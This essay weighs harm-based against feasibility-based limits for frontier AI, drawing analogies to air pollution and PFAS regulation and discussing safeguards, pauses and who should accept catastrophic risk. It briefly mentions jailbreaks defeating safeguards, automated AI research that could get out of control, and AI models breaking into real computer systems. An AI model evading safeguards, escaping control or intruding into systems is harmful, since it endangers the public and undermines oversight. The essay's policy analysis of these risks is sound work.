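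Soot is an unwanted by-product, so engineers can often reduce it without changing what a factory makes, but capability is what AI companies sell. A strict limit on a model's knowledge of biology would also limit its use in medicine, and a developer would have strong reasons to interpret the limit so that its model fell below it. This favours feasible duties over a harm-based cap on ability. The same argument does not count against a strict limit on the danger that remains after safeguards, since no legitimate customer needs help with a weapon. Anthropic's early filters wrongly blocked well under 1 per cent of ordinary requests, so for known weapons developers can apparently remove much of the danger with little effect on the product. Automated AI research is a harder case, because the ability the company wants to use is the one that could get out of control.

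WHO can publish a guideline that nearly every city exceeds because it has no factories of its own to close. An AI developer that sets itself a harm-based threshold may have to stop earning money when it crosses it. Pollution regulation therefore supports harm-based limits much more strongly when a public body sets them than when companies set their own. A self-imposed rule is more likely to last if the company can feasibly follow it, and if the company also publishes what it considers safe, others can at least hold it to that standard. Independence does not guarantee a correct figure, since the EFSA and BfR limits for BPA differ a thousandfold, but neither agency had a product to protect and each could check the other's calculation.

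If a city tightens its air pollution limits too slowly, people suffer in the meantime, but the air clears soon after the sources stop. Interim targets depend on being able to tighten them later. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can do this by adding filters or withdrawing the model, but not once it has published the weights or someone has stolen them. Published or stolen weights are more like PFAS, which stay in groundwater long after production ends, than like soot. This strongly favours a harm-based limit for open release and theft, which the developer must meet beforehand. Interim targets based on what is feasible are easier to defend for models that stay under the developer's control.

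### Evidence that could move the two sides

Much of the disagreement depends on whether safeguards hold. If they do, it matters little that every frontier model has crossed a capability threshold, and developers can reasonably continue while they improve their protections. The case for waiting is much stronger if determined people can usually get past the safeguards. Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks is encouraging, but it shows only that the company can match the outsiders it pays, and state hackers may be better than both. Anthropic also held back new models because the filters were not good enough, which shows that safeguards that suit one generation may not suit the next. Testers whom the developer did not choose could provide better evidence by reporting how often they got complete and usable help, how long it took them, and how long each weakness went unfixed.

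The sides also disagree about whether rivals would follow a pause. Karnofsky thought in February 2026 that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he believes good practices spread. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is one executive's impression, and it concerns practices that help a company recruit, which may spread more easily than practices that delay its work by months.

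Companies have copied one another's documents: according to GovAI, eleven others adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first. But it is easy to publish a framework or to support a slowdown in general terms. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described a rare agreement among the major companies in September on the need to slow down, while other forces pushed for acceleration. OpenAI paused in August and September after problems with its own models, so those pauses do not show that one company will stop because another has. Anthropic's delay is a better test. Johnson reports that Amodei meant it partly to nudge other companies towards calling for a larger halt. It would support his approach if a competitor now delayed a training run without having had an incident of its own, and count against it if the companies just behind used the six weeks to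 catch up.

Publishing both figures makes sense mainly if a visible gap creates pressure to close it. The record on pollution is mixed. The EU moved its legal limit for fine particles towards WHO's guideline in 2024, but only after leaving a large gap for many years. In AI, members of Congress put forward three major bills in the months after Anthropic published its stricter recommendations, and Amodei now wants a law that would let the government decide when a pause is needed. It is hard to credit the published gap with much of this, because AI models had broken into real computer systems over the summer and Johnson describes a broad backlash against AI among voters in the November elections. The clearest sign of an effect would be a developer that reported a shortfall in one risk report, faced questions about it from legislators or customers, and had reduced it by the next report.

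The last disagreement is about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Under Anthropic's policy, its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision on a risk report. Yet Anthropic says in the same policy that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to argue that their systems were safe, and whether those arguments were good enough. Amodei prefers pauses in training to limits on computing power, because a company that cannot proceed without safeguards has a reason to invent them. This is the main argument for harm-based limits, and he uses it to support a rule that would bind every company.

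Evidence can show who judges models more accurately. METR and Anthropic have disagreed about whether Anthropic's models might be past the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic has since given METR and other evaluators access much like an employee's. If these evaluators keep reaching the same conclusions as the company, there is less reason to take the judgement away from it. But accuracy does not settle who should accept the risk. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm do not work for an AI company or own shares in one, and even a company that estimated the danger perfectly would be accepting it on their behalf.
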